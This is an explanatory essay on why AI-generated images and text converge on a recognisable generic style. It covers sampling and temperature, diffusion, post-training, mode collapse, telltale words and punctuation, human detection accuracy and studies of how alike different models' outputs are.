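# The "AI look": why generated images and text converge on a generic style

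## What is the "AI look", and how do these models make an image or a text?

The "AI look" is the surface style by which people recognise an image or a text as machine-made. It appears in pictures that a program generates from a written request (a prompt) and in chatbots' prose.

Goree's *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* describes a typical picture that the image generator Midjourney made from the one-word prompt "Armadillo". An armadillo-like animal fills the middle third of the frame. The ground goes from blurred to sharp and back to blurred, with mountains and clouds behind it, and the borders between foreground, background and sky divide the picture into almost perfect thirds. Light hits the animal from behind but the background from every side. The colours are all muted yellows and blues, and even the dirt looks clean. The setting resembles the mesas of southern Utah, although armadillos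 don't live there.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) gives a typical example of generated text. Asked for a metaphor about time, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open language model, wrote "Time is a river—silent, relentless, carving canyons in the soul". The sentence does what the prompt asked and nothing is wrong with it, but many readers will feel that they have read it before.

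### Style, repetition and resemblance

People who complain that AI output "all looks the same" may mean that everything a model produces shares a surface style, that one model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, or that models from different companies give similar answers. A model can show any one of these patterns without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

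A model could write ten thousand stories with different plots and characters, all in one recognisable style. Chatbots have their own styles, on top of whatever style they share. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a given answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on answers it had not seen in training, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, so much of what distinguishes the chatbots is their choice of words. It also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

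Repetition within one model is easiest to see when the prompt leaves everything open. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) gave six image generators 150 abstract concepts and asked for three images of each, with no hint of what to show. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was the best at getting the concept across, with 90.4% of its images passing, but it was also the most repetitive. It kept drawing marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. For 112 of the 150 concepts, its images fell below the midpoint for all six models in both visual variety and variety of ideas. This is a comparison with the other five generators, not an absolute measure of sameness, and three images per concept is a small sample. The generator NextStep-1.1 repeated itself less obviously. For 31.3% of concepts, its style and composition changed from image to image but the underlying metaphor stayed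 the same, so a measure of visual difference alone would have counted these images as varied.

The images a generator makes from one prompt are similar enough to each other, and different enough from other generators' images, that a simple method can usually identify the generator. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) made 30 images with each of 22 generators for each of 280 prompts. They turned every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content and style, and averaged the embeddings for each generator. They then assigned a new image to the generator with the nearest average. This method picked the right generator 91% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for guessing.

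The claim that different models resemble each other has drawn the most attention. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "inter-model homogeneity" and distinguishes it from "intra-model repetition", in which one model repeats itself. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of an iPhone case collection. In principle, models can resemble each other without repeating themselves. If two models both drew evenly on the same thousand plots, each would seldom repeat itself, but nobody could tell one model's stories from the other's. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that some resemblance is harmless, since two answers to one prompt are bound to share a topic and a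 format.

### Drawing a text token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / sum of exp(z_j)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of "umbrella", which a model may split into "um" and "brella". The probability of "umbrella" is then that of "um" times that of "brella" given "um". Early draws matter a great deal because they affect all the later ones. Once "river"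 has followed "Time is a", for example, the text is more likely to go on to mention canyons.

Users and developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is, through a setting called temperature, written T. It divides every score by T before the softmax, which has the same effect as replacing each probability p_i by

p_i^(1/T) / sum of p_j^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares them to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38, to give about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 2 the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts probability toward the most likely token, while raising it spreads probability more evenly.

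The effect looks modest for one token, but it compounds. Over ten tokens with these same odds, the chance of drawing the most likely token every time is about 1 in 1,000 at T = 1 and about 1 in 66 at T = 0.5. As Jo notes, temperature cannot change the ranking, so the most likely token stays the most likely at every setting.

Many systems also remove the least likely tokens from the list before picking one. With "top-p" sampling at 0.9, a common choice in the experiments on sameness, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 90%.

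### Mean and mode

The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. The mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability, and may itself never occur. If six of ten photographs show a black cat and four show a white cat, the mode is a black cat. The mean, taken over the brightness of the fur, is a dark grey cat, which is in none of the photographs.

Goree did something similar with real and generated pictures, averaging many of them pixel by pixel and raising the contrast so the results wouldn't look grey. The average Midjourney picture still had a blue band around the edges of its top third, where the sky usually goes. A common composition can therefore remain visible in the average, even though no single Midjourney picture looks like it.

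Words have no mean in this sense, but they do have a mode, the most common answer. Jo uses questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each of which 100 people had answered. To "Besides books, name something people read", 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards, so the mode is "magazines". A model that always answered "magazines" would make the best single guess every time, but it would never produce any of the answers the other 51 people gave.

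Metaphors about time are more lopsided. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a time metaphor, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Another comparison was to a sculptor, in 18.4% of responses, followed by a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several comparisons. The models also produced many rarer images, such as a glacier or a candle, but a user who asks once will probably get a river.

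Lowering the temperature moves a model's output towards its mode. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token at every step. This does not always produce the most likely text overall, because a slightly less likely first word may lead to a much more likely continuation.

### Removing noise to make an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models, or close relatives known as flow-matching models. (Some produce an image token by token, much as a language model produces text.) To train one, developers take real images and mix them with random noise, which looks like the static on an old television. A noisy image x_t is a weighted sum,

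x_t = a_t × (original image) + b_t × (random noise)

where the weight a_t shrinks and b_t grows until only static is left. The network sees the noisy image, usually with a caption, and has to estimate the noise in it. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates improve.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats the step on the slightly cleaner result. The early steps determine the layout and large shapes, and the later steps fill in the textures and edges. The prompt influences every step, and a setting called guidance controls how strongly.

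A language model makes a random draw for each token and can't revise it afterward. Many diffusion systems use chance only once, to create the opening static, and then rework the whole picture at every step. Different static should therefore produce different pictures. When a generator keeps returning the same bird in flight from different static, its training has led many starting points to much the same picture.

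### The stages of training

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and much of the argument over the AI look concerns which stage is to blame.

Chatbots begin with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Sun and colleagues point out that different companies' training texts overlap heavily, often drawing on the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A base model continues the text it is given. It may well follow a question with three more, because the web contains lists of questions.

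In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model pairs of a request and a good response, and it learns to produce similar responses. Standard datasets can hold millions of pairs, but Fortier and colleagues cite work in which a thousand or fewer were enough, on the assumption that the base model already contains the knowledge it needs.

In preference training, people (or a model that imitates them) compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train the language model to produce responses like the preferred ones. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model.

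In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score doesn't have to come from anyone's taste. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families of open models go through SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in that order, and researchers can test the model after each stage. Image generators often go through similar stages, with attractive pictures and people's ratings of pictures in place of model answers.

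### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few possibilities even though many would be valid. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because that question has only one valid answer.

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell those images from real ones. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, defines mode collapse, also known as "the Helvetica scenario", as what happens when a generator turns several different random inputs into the same output. Complete collapse was rare in practice, but partial collapse was common, and a generator might produce many images with the same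 colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. "Mode" here means any peak of a distribution that has many, rather than only the single most probable outcome. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that a collapsed generator produces samples from only some of the peaks.

Goodfellow's tentative explanation is that the outcome depends on which network adapts to the other. If the discriminator can adapt fully to whatever the generator does, the generator does best only by reproducing the whole range of the real data. If the generator can adapt fully to a fixed discriminator, it does best by turning every input into the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. GAN training updates both networks together, but in practice it often behaves like the second case. In a toy example with several clusters of points, the generator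 produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, first applied the term to language models. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same evasive reply every time, that there is no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to a single token. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

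Janus also tried the obvious remedy of raising the temperature. The replies changed little at 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9. The formula shows why. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the only two alternatives have 0.009 and 0.001, the first still has about 0.96 at T = 1.4. A real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and a temperature high enough to make the top token much less likely makes all of those more likely too.

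The post, including its title, originally blamed RLHF. Janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and added a correction at the top, but the observations still held and the name "mode collapse" stuck. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relayed OpenAI's description of the actual method, "FeedME", which was supervised fine-tuning on samples that people had rated highly. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, measured collapse as a rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the spread of its probabilities, and found more of it in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF.

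The meaning of "mode collapse" has kept widening since. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term to any loss of variety after post-training (all the training that follows the base model), and counts both "ChatGPTese" and "the Midjourney look" among its symptoms. This use has some precedent, since Goodfellow already counted repeated colours and textures as partial collapse. But because it covers both style and repetition, it makes it easy to mistake evidence of a house style for evidence that a model can't produce varied output. Gwern also suggests that the problem persists because each output looks better on its own after post-training, and the loss of variety shows only when someone looks at many outputs together.

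Model collapse, which is different from mode collapse, is the loss of rare kinds of output when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. It therefore requires several generations of models and AI-made training data. Mode collapse can happen in a single model trained only on human work, as it did in GANs trained on real photographs.

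## Which features mark AI images and AI writing, and can people spot them?

### Texture, colour and faces

Midjourney's picture of an armadillo has a centred subject, a division into thirds and a matched pair of colours. Goree points out that beginning photographers learn these as rules of thumb. Painters of popular kitsch such as Thomas Kinkade use them too, so composition alone can't show that a picture was generated.

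Texture is a more useful clue. The Fourier transform splits a picture into coarse patterns, which make up its shapes, and fine patterns, which make up its texture. Goree reproduces Fourier plots made for GenImage, a dataset of generated pictures. Real photographs contain a lot of fine detail and noise, spread over all frequencies, while Midjourney's pictures contain very little, mostly at a few particular frequencies. This lack of fine detail shows up as smooth skin and clean dirt. Pictures from BigGAN, an older GAN, had plenty of fine noise, but it clustered at regularly spaced frequencies and also looked unnatural.

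Goree also says that image generators almost always depict something, even when the prompt names a mood or an abstraction. Given the prompt "a chaotic world", OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a swirl of people and things. A Jackson Pollock drip painting, by contrast, can suggest chaos without showing any object.

*AI systems and humans ‘see’ the world differently* (Thomson, 2025) reports a study, published in the journal *Visual Communication*, that compared generated pictures with human originals. Thomson asked a language model to describe a set of hand-drawn illustrations and a set of photographs, then gave the descriptions to an AI tool to turn back into pictures. The new pictures had brighter, more vivid colours than the originals. They were boxier than the drawings, which used more organic shapes. They were also more sensational. For example, a single car in one photograph became part of a long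 column of cars.

The descriptions mostly left out colour, depth and cultural context, such as Arabic or Hebrew writing. The generator had to fill in the colours itself, and it produced vivid ones. The study provides good evidence about defaults but little about what a generator can do when a prompt asks for muted colours.

Generated faces also have a default look. In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?*, Noam Elcott and Tim Trombley prompted Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image generator in mid-2024, for a mother and child on a truck in the style of Dorothea Lange. Lange photographed the rural poor during the Great Depression, but the result looked more like a publicity still from an old Hollywood film, with airbrushed skin, shiny white teeth and fresh, clean clothes. They found the same broad smiles, waxy skin, piercing eyes and high cheekbones on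 many other subjects, including destitute farmers. They blame scores that reward attractive pictures. When they trained the model further on about 1,000 of Lange's photographs, its pictures came much closer to her style, although it still garbled the hands.

Roland Meyer, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, has described the typical light in AI images. *The robotic school* (2025) reports that Meyer saw scenes in Midjourney images from early 2023 that "shine and sparkle, as if illuminated from within". Many of the images contrast warm, earthy tones with metallic blues and greens, and deep shadows with brightly lit areas. Meyer thinks the glow appears because the generator imitates training pictures lit from many different angles instead of calculating how light falls from one source. This would also account for the inconsistent lighting on the armadillo.

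### Is there a single AI style?

David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, rejects the idea. He said in the same article that the look of Midjourney's images had changed radically five times in twelve months and would keep changing, because "people want diversity". The version released that March had already reduced some of the previous version's tendencies.

The look of AI images has changed since 2018, when Christie's sold "Edmond de Belamy", a blurry, unfinished-looking imitation of an eighteenth-century portrait. Early output from the generators that followed often had hands with too many fingers. By late 2024, Elcott and Trombley found the anatomy nearly flawless in pictures from DALL-E 3, Grok and Flux, but thought the style had got worse, since none of the three came near Lange's. Thomson's saturated examples from ChatGPT date from 2025, when users also complained of a brownish or yellow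 cast. By 2026, a viewer who looks for extra fingers will miss most generated pictures. The remaining signs are in the finish and the content. For example, GPT-Image-2 tends to draw freedom as a bird in flight.

This history rests on critics' descriptions of examples, which are weaker evidence than the word counts available for text. It fits the test by Naseh and colleagues, though, who could usually tell 22 generators apart by their pictures. Holz is right that no single style covers them all, but a style that changes every few months can still be recognisable in any given month. Some features have also persisted across several versions and companies. Critics noted gloss and strong colour in Midjourney in 2023, Stable Diffusion XL in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2025.

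### Grammar and vocabulary

Researchers can measure prose more exactly, because a program can count words and constructions. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues began with 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, transcribed speech and television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the author's own next 500 words, so that subject and genre were the same. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

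The team counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did, and passives that leave out the agent about half as often. The resulting style is dense and heavy with nouns, and the instruction-tuned models wrote this way even when the sample they were given was informal speech.

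Some words stood out far more than any construction. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of the texts it wrote for the study. Both words are ordinary in a novel but look odd in a newspaper report or an academic paper, and GPT-4o used them across genres. The models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

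The base versions of Llama 3 wrote much more like people than the instruction-tuned models did. A simple statistical classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it was right more than 90% of the time for the instruction-tuned models. Larger models had much the same habits as smaller ones. Model families differed more, with both GPT-4o models joining clauses with words like "and" less often than people did, and all the Llama models doing so more often. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a similar comparison in English and Czech. Base models again generally wrote more like people, all models were less humanlike in Czech, and the differences from human writing varied so much by model and genre that there was "no single 'AI language'".

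AI-written news has also become less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news text from base models trained before 2023 with text from instruction-tuned models trained up to 2024. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and a much narrower range of words, while human news prose stayed as varied as before. Because only the newer models were instruction-tuned, the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of model age.

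The style appears even when a model only revises a person's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when three models revised people's essays, adjectives rose by 57–90% and pronouns fell by 40–60%, which removes much of the writer's "I" and "we". Even when the models were asked for minimal edits, adjectives rose by 40–87%. People who revised the essays themselves typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

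### How to estimate AI use from one word

The traces that models leave when they edit also appear in published writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Its method comes from COVID research that estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years.

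For each word, let p be the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. The expected share for 2024, written q, continues the trend from 2021 to 2022 for two more years:

q(2024) = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

The "max" means that a word in decline gets a flat projection, so the expected share is never lower than the share in 2022. This makes the estimate of excess use cautious. The formula skips 2023, because ChatGPT was already in use by then. Two numbers then describe the excess:

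gap = p(2024) − q(2024)

ratio = p(2024) / q(2024)

The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. If language models caused that excess, at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts were written or edited with one, which is about 78,000 of the roughly 1.5 million papers that the database adds each year. The true figure must be higher, because the excess leaves out abstracts that a model edited without adding "potential" and model-edited abstracts whose authors would have used the word anyway.

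The ratio highlights rarer words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it is still too rare to be much help in estimating the total.

To get closer to the true figure, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "additionally", gave a gap of 13.4%. A separate group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for 2024. The same measure gave a gap of 6.9% for four COVID-related words in 2021.

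During the pandemic, nearly all the excess words were about the subject of the research, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were stylistic, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

The lower bound on AI use was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for papers from China and South Korea. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together and 25% for the journal *Sensors*. Kobak and colleagues warn against reading these figures simply as rates of use, because native English speakers may use the models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse. The method also can't distinguish a "crucial" written by a model from one written by a scientist who picked up the habit from reading AI text, though they expect that effect to be much smaller.

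### Why "delve"?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tried to explain ChatGPT's word choices. They first listed 50 words whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", significantly more than the original authors had. This comparison was needed because a word can spike for other reasons. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

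To test whether the training data explained ChatGPT's overuse of the 21 words, Juzek and Ward checked scientific abstracts, news, Wikipedia articles and Wikipedia discussions. The words were far rarer in all of them than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common in everyday English. They found no support for it in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, though the collection held only about a million words for most varieties.

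They then compared the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, using a score that is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. ChatGPT's abstracts scored slightly higher than human ones on the base version (1.633 against 1.616) but clearly lower on the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). Since the two versions share an architecture, this difference points to post-training. It doesn't show that the 21 words were responsible, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

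The last test was meant to show whether human raters might have taught the models to use the 21 words. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one with none. The result was inconclusive. Participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve" in an opening sentence, so by 2024 they may already have been reacting to its reputation.

That reputation may now be changing how people write. Alex Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *LLM style*, summarises a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. The students' use of eight words associated with ChatGPT rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, then fell in 2025. But the bibliography also describes Siler's 2026 study of 7.3 million journal articles, in which words like "underscore" and "meticulous" kept spreading through 2025.

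### Contrasts, threes and dashes

Current models have other habits, such as stating a claim by rejecting an alternative. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted constructions of this kind in 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, or from about one use to about seven in a 7,000-word paper. "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201, but many of the 2019 matches were false, and correcting for those makes the rise roughly tenfold. "Not X but Y", the most mocked form, rose much less, and "instead of" became rarer.

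To see how models write without a human co-author, the team had them write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows uses per 1,000 words for 200 papers from 2019.

| Who wrote the papers | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o used these contrasts no more than people did, so the pattern is newer. It also appears in other companies' models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though less often than the two newer GPT models. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a study by Druck and others of web articles, which counted a wider range of corrective phrases, including "not just" and "does not". It found that GPT-6 Astra used them about 12 times as often as people had before ChatGPT.

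Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which paper each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, and about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. There were only two readers, and both had expected the newer papers to annoy them, but their disagreement suggests that readers tire of the repetition and not of any particular sentence.

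Groups of three are another common complaint. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports an average of 7.13 per document in model-written texts and 3.73 in texts by human experts. Rhetorical questions were less common in the model-written texts, at 2.28 per document compared with more than 5 in the human ones. The counts aren't adjusted for document length, but length alone can't explain why the models used more groups of three and fewer rhetorical questions.

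According to *LLM style*, the 2026 study *StoryScope* distinguished generated stories from human ones by their plots and themes. The generated stories over-explained their themes and had tidy, single-thread plots. Each company's models also had their own quirks. GPT models often used dream sequences, for example, while tension rose very little in Claude's stories.

Use of the em dash, the most famous sign of AI writing, varies widely between models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, but the newer GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 and two Llama models used none. When explicitly told to avoid em dashes in a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none.

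### How well people tell the difference

Generated pictures have fooled experts as well as the public. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with a black-and-white portrait of two women, then declined the prize and revealed that the picture was AI-generated. At about the same time, a fake photograph of the pope in a puffer jacket fooled many Twitter users. These cases show that a generated picture can pass as a photograph when nobody is looking for a fake. We can't calculate an accuracy rate from them, because nobody counted the generated pictures that viewers recognized. Famous fakes are also the best of many attempts. For example, the designer Nick St Pierre needed hundreds of tries to get one Midjourney image right.

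Controlled tests of whether people can spot AI text seem to give conflicting results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments on news texts by human writers and six language models, and couldn't reliably tell which were which. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), annotators read 300 non-fiction articles, some of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used such models for writing was wrong on only one article. The five did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, and they remained accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or tried to make it sound more human.

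Experience probably explains most of the difference. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) quotes Malin Hay of the *London Review of Books* on what is evidently the same experiment. Half of the articles were AI-generated, and four other participants, who rarely or never used ChatGPT, did about as well as chance. Loth and colleagues' participants made only about two judgments each, so they had little opportunity to practise, and an average across a thousand people would hide a few skilled ones.

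The rate of one error in 300 overstates how accurate individual readers are, because a majority vote cancels out single mistakes. If five judges made their errors independently and each was right 93% of the time, their vote would also be wrong about once in 300 articles. The sample of nine people was also small, and those who use chatbots every day at work may differ from the others in ways besides experience.

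In their written explanations, the experts relied heavily on particular words, along with subtler features that are hard for automatic detectors to assess. The words change with each generation of models, so a reader who learned to look for "tapestry" in 2024 would have to learn new words for GPT-6. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist who studies detection, said in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that research doesn't show that people are good at spotting AI in all conditions. People tend to think they are good at it once they know the telltale signs.

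### Which signs are weak evidence

A feature is good evidence of AI writing only if models use it much more often than people who write the same kind of text. Em dashes don't meet this standard. Freeburg counted them in eight published essays and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, so at least one human essayist used them more often than any of the twelve models. Eight essays are too few to establish a normal human rate, but they show that frequent em dashes don't prove a model wrote the text. The absence of em dashes doesn't prove human authorship either, because GPT-5.4 and Llama use few or none.

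Some visual signs are also unreliable. Smartphone cameras produce the same mix of deep shadow and bright light by combining several exposures, and Instagram popularized the pairing of teal and orange long before it appeared in generated images.

The word "tapestry" is stronger evidence of AI writing in a news report than in a novel, where people use it too. Its absence is weak evidence of human writing, because it was missing from 77% of even GPT-4o's texts. Wikipedia's editors similarly write in their guide to AI writing, which FlowingData quotes, that human text can show any of the listed signs because the models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia's own. They add that the signs involving punctuation and formatting may not apply outside Wikipedia.

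The everyday writing that readers compare AI text with is also changing. For *How much of the internet is written with AI*, Pew Research Center collected almost half a million English-language web pages from the past five years. It found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on today's web as in 2023, and Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list of three or more) are up by 62%. People who read these pages every day may well start to write the same way.

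Combining many features works far better than relying on one, but it still leads to false accusations. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on all 66 of their features to identify whether a person or one of the six models wrote a text. It labeled only 4.2% of the models' texts as human, but it attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model. Among 1,000 human texts and 100 generated ones, a classifier with those error rates would flag about 96 of the generated texts and 98 of the human ones as generated.

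## How alike are the outputs of different models?

Detectors work because chatbots share habits of style that most people don't have. Two chatbots could share these habits and still give different answers to the same question. Findings on how often their answers match depend heavily on how researchers decide whether two answers are the same.

### How to measure likeness

The usual method for text relies on embeddings, which work much as they do for images: answers with similar meanings should get similar lists of numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

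similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

Cosine similarity works for answers of any length and can detect paraphrases, but it combines topic, wording, length and layout into one number. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well it tracks ideas by having a language model group the answers to 15 prompts by core idea. They then compared pairs of answers that shared an idea with pairs that didn't. For a typical prompt, the pair with the shared idea had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

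Exact matching is cruder but easier to interpret, since two models either give the same word or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot in which an embedding measure rated the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 the most unusual of the group, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, ERNIE was more conventional than most of the other models. Exact matching only suits very short answers, however, so it can't be used to compare tone or plot.

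People can judge qualities that no formula captures, but they need a specific question. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters pairs of image sets for which the right answer was known. When asked only which set of four images was more diverse, raters were right 30% of the time, no better than chance. When the question named an attribute, such as colour, they were right 82.5% of the time. With sets of eight, they were right 53.3% of the time when the attribute was named, and 77.9% when they also had to count the variants in each set first.

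### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. More than half of the queries asked for creative writing, and about 15% asked for brainstorming. For the main experiments, the team gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, running each query 50 times per model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The paper discusses 25 of the models in detail.

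For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity across all pairs of the 50 answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both of those models are Alibaba's, so the phrases that DeepSeek and GPT-4o both used to advertise iPhone cases are better evidence of convergence.

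Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a query, picked out the 50 that were most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the average should also be compared with an upper reference point. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, though the comparison is rough because the 50 most similar answers aren't a random draw.

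The paper's best-known example is the prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 answers to two dimensions, plotted them, and reported "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How many metaphors for time?

Schaeffer and colleagues reject this description because a flat plot of embeddings loses most of the detail. In their own data, the two plotted dimensions held only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They therefore had a language model read each answer and note what it compared time to, which produced the 80.5% share for river. Weaver was only the fourth most common comparison.

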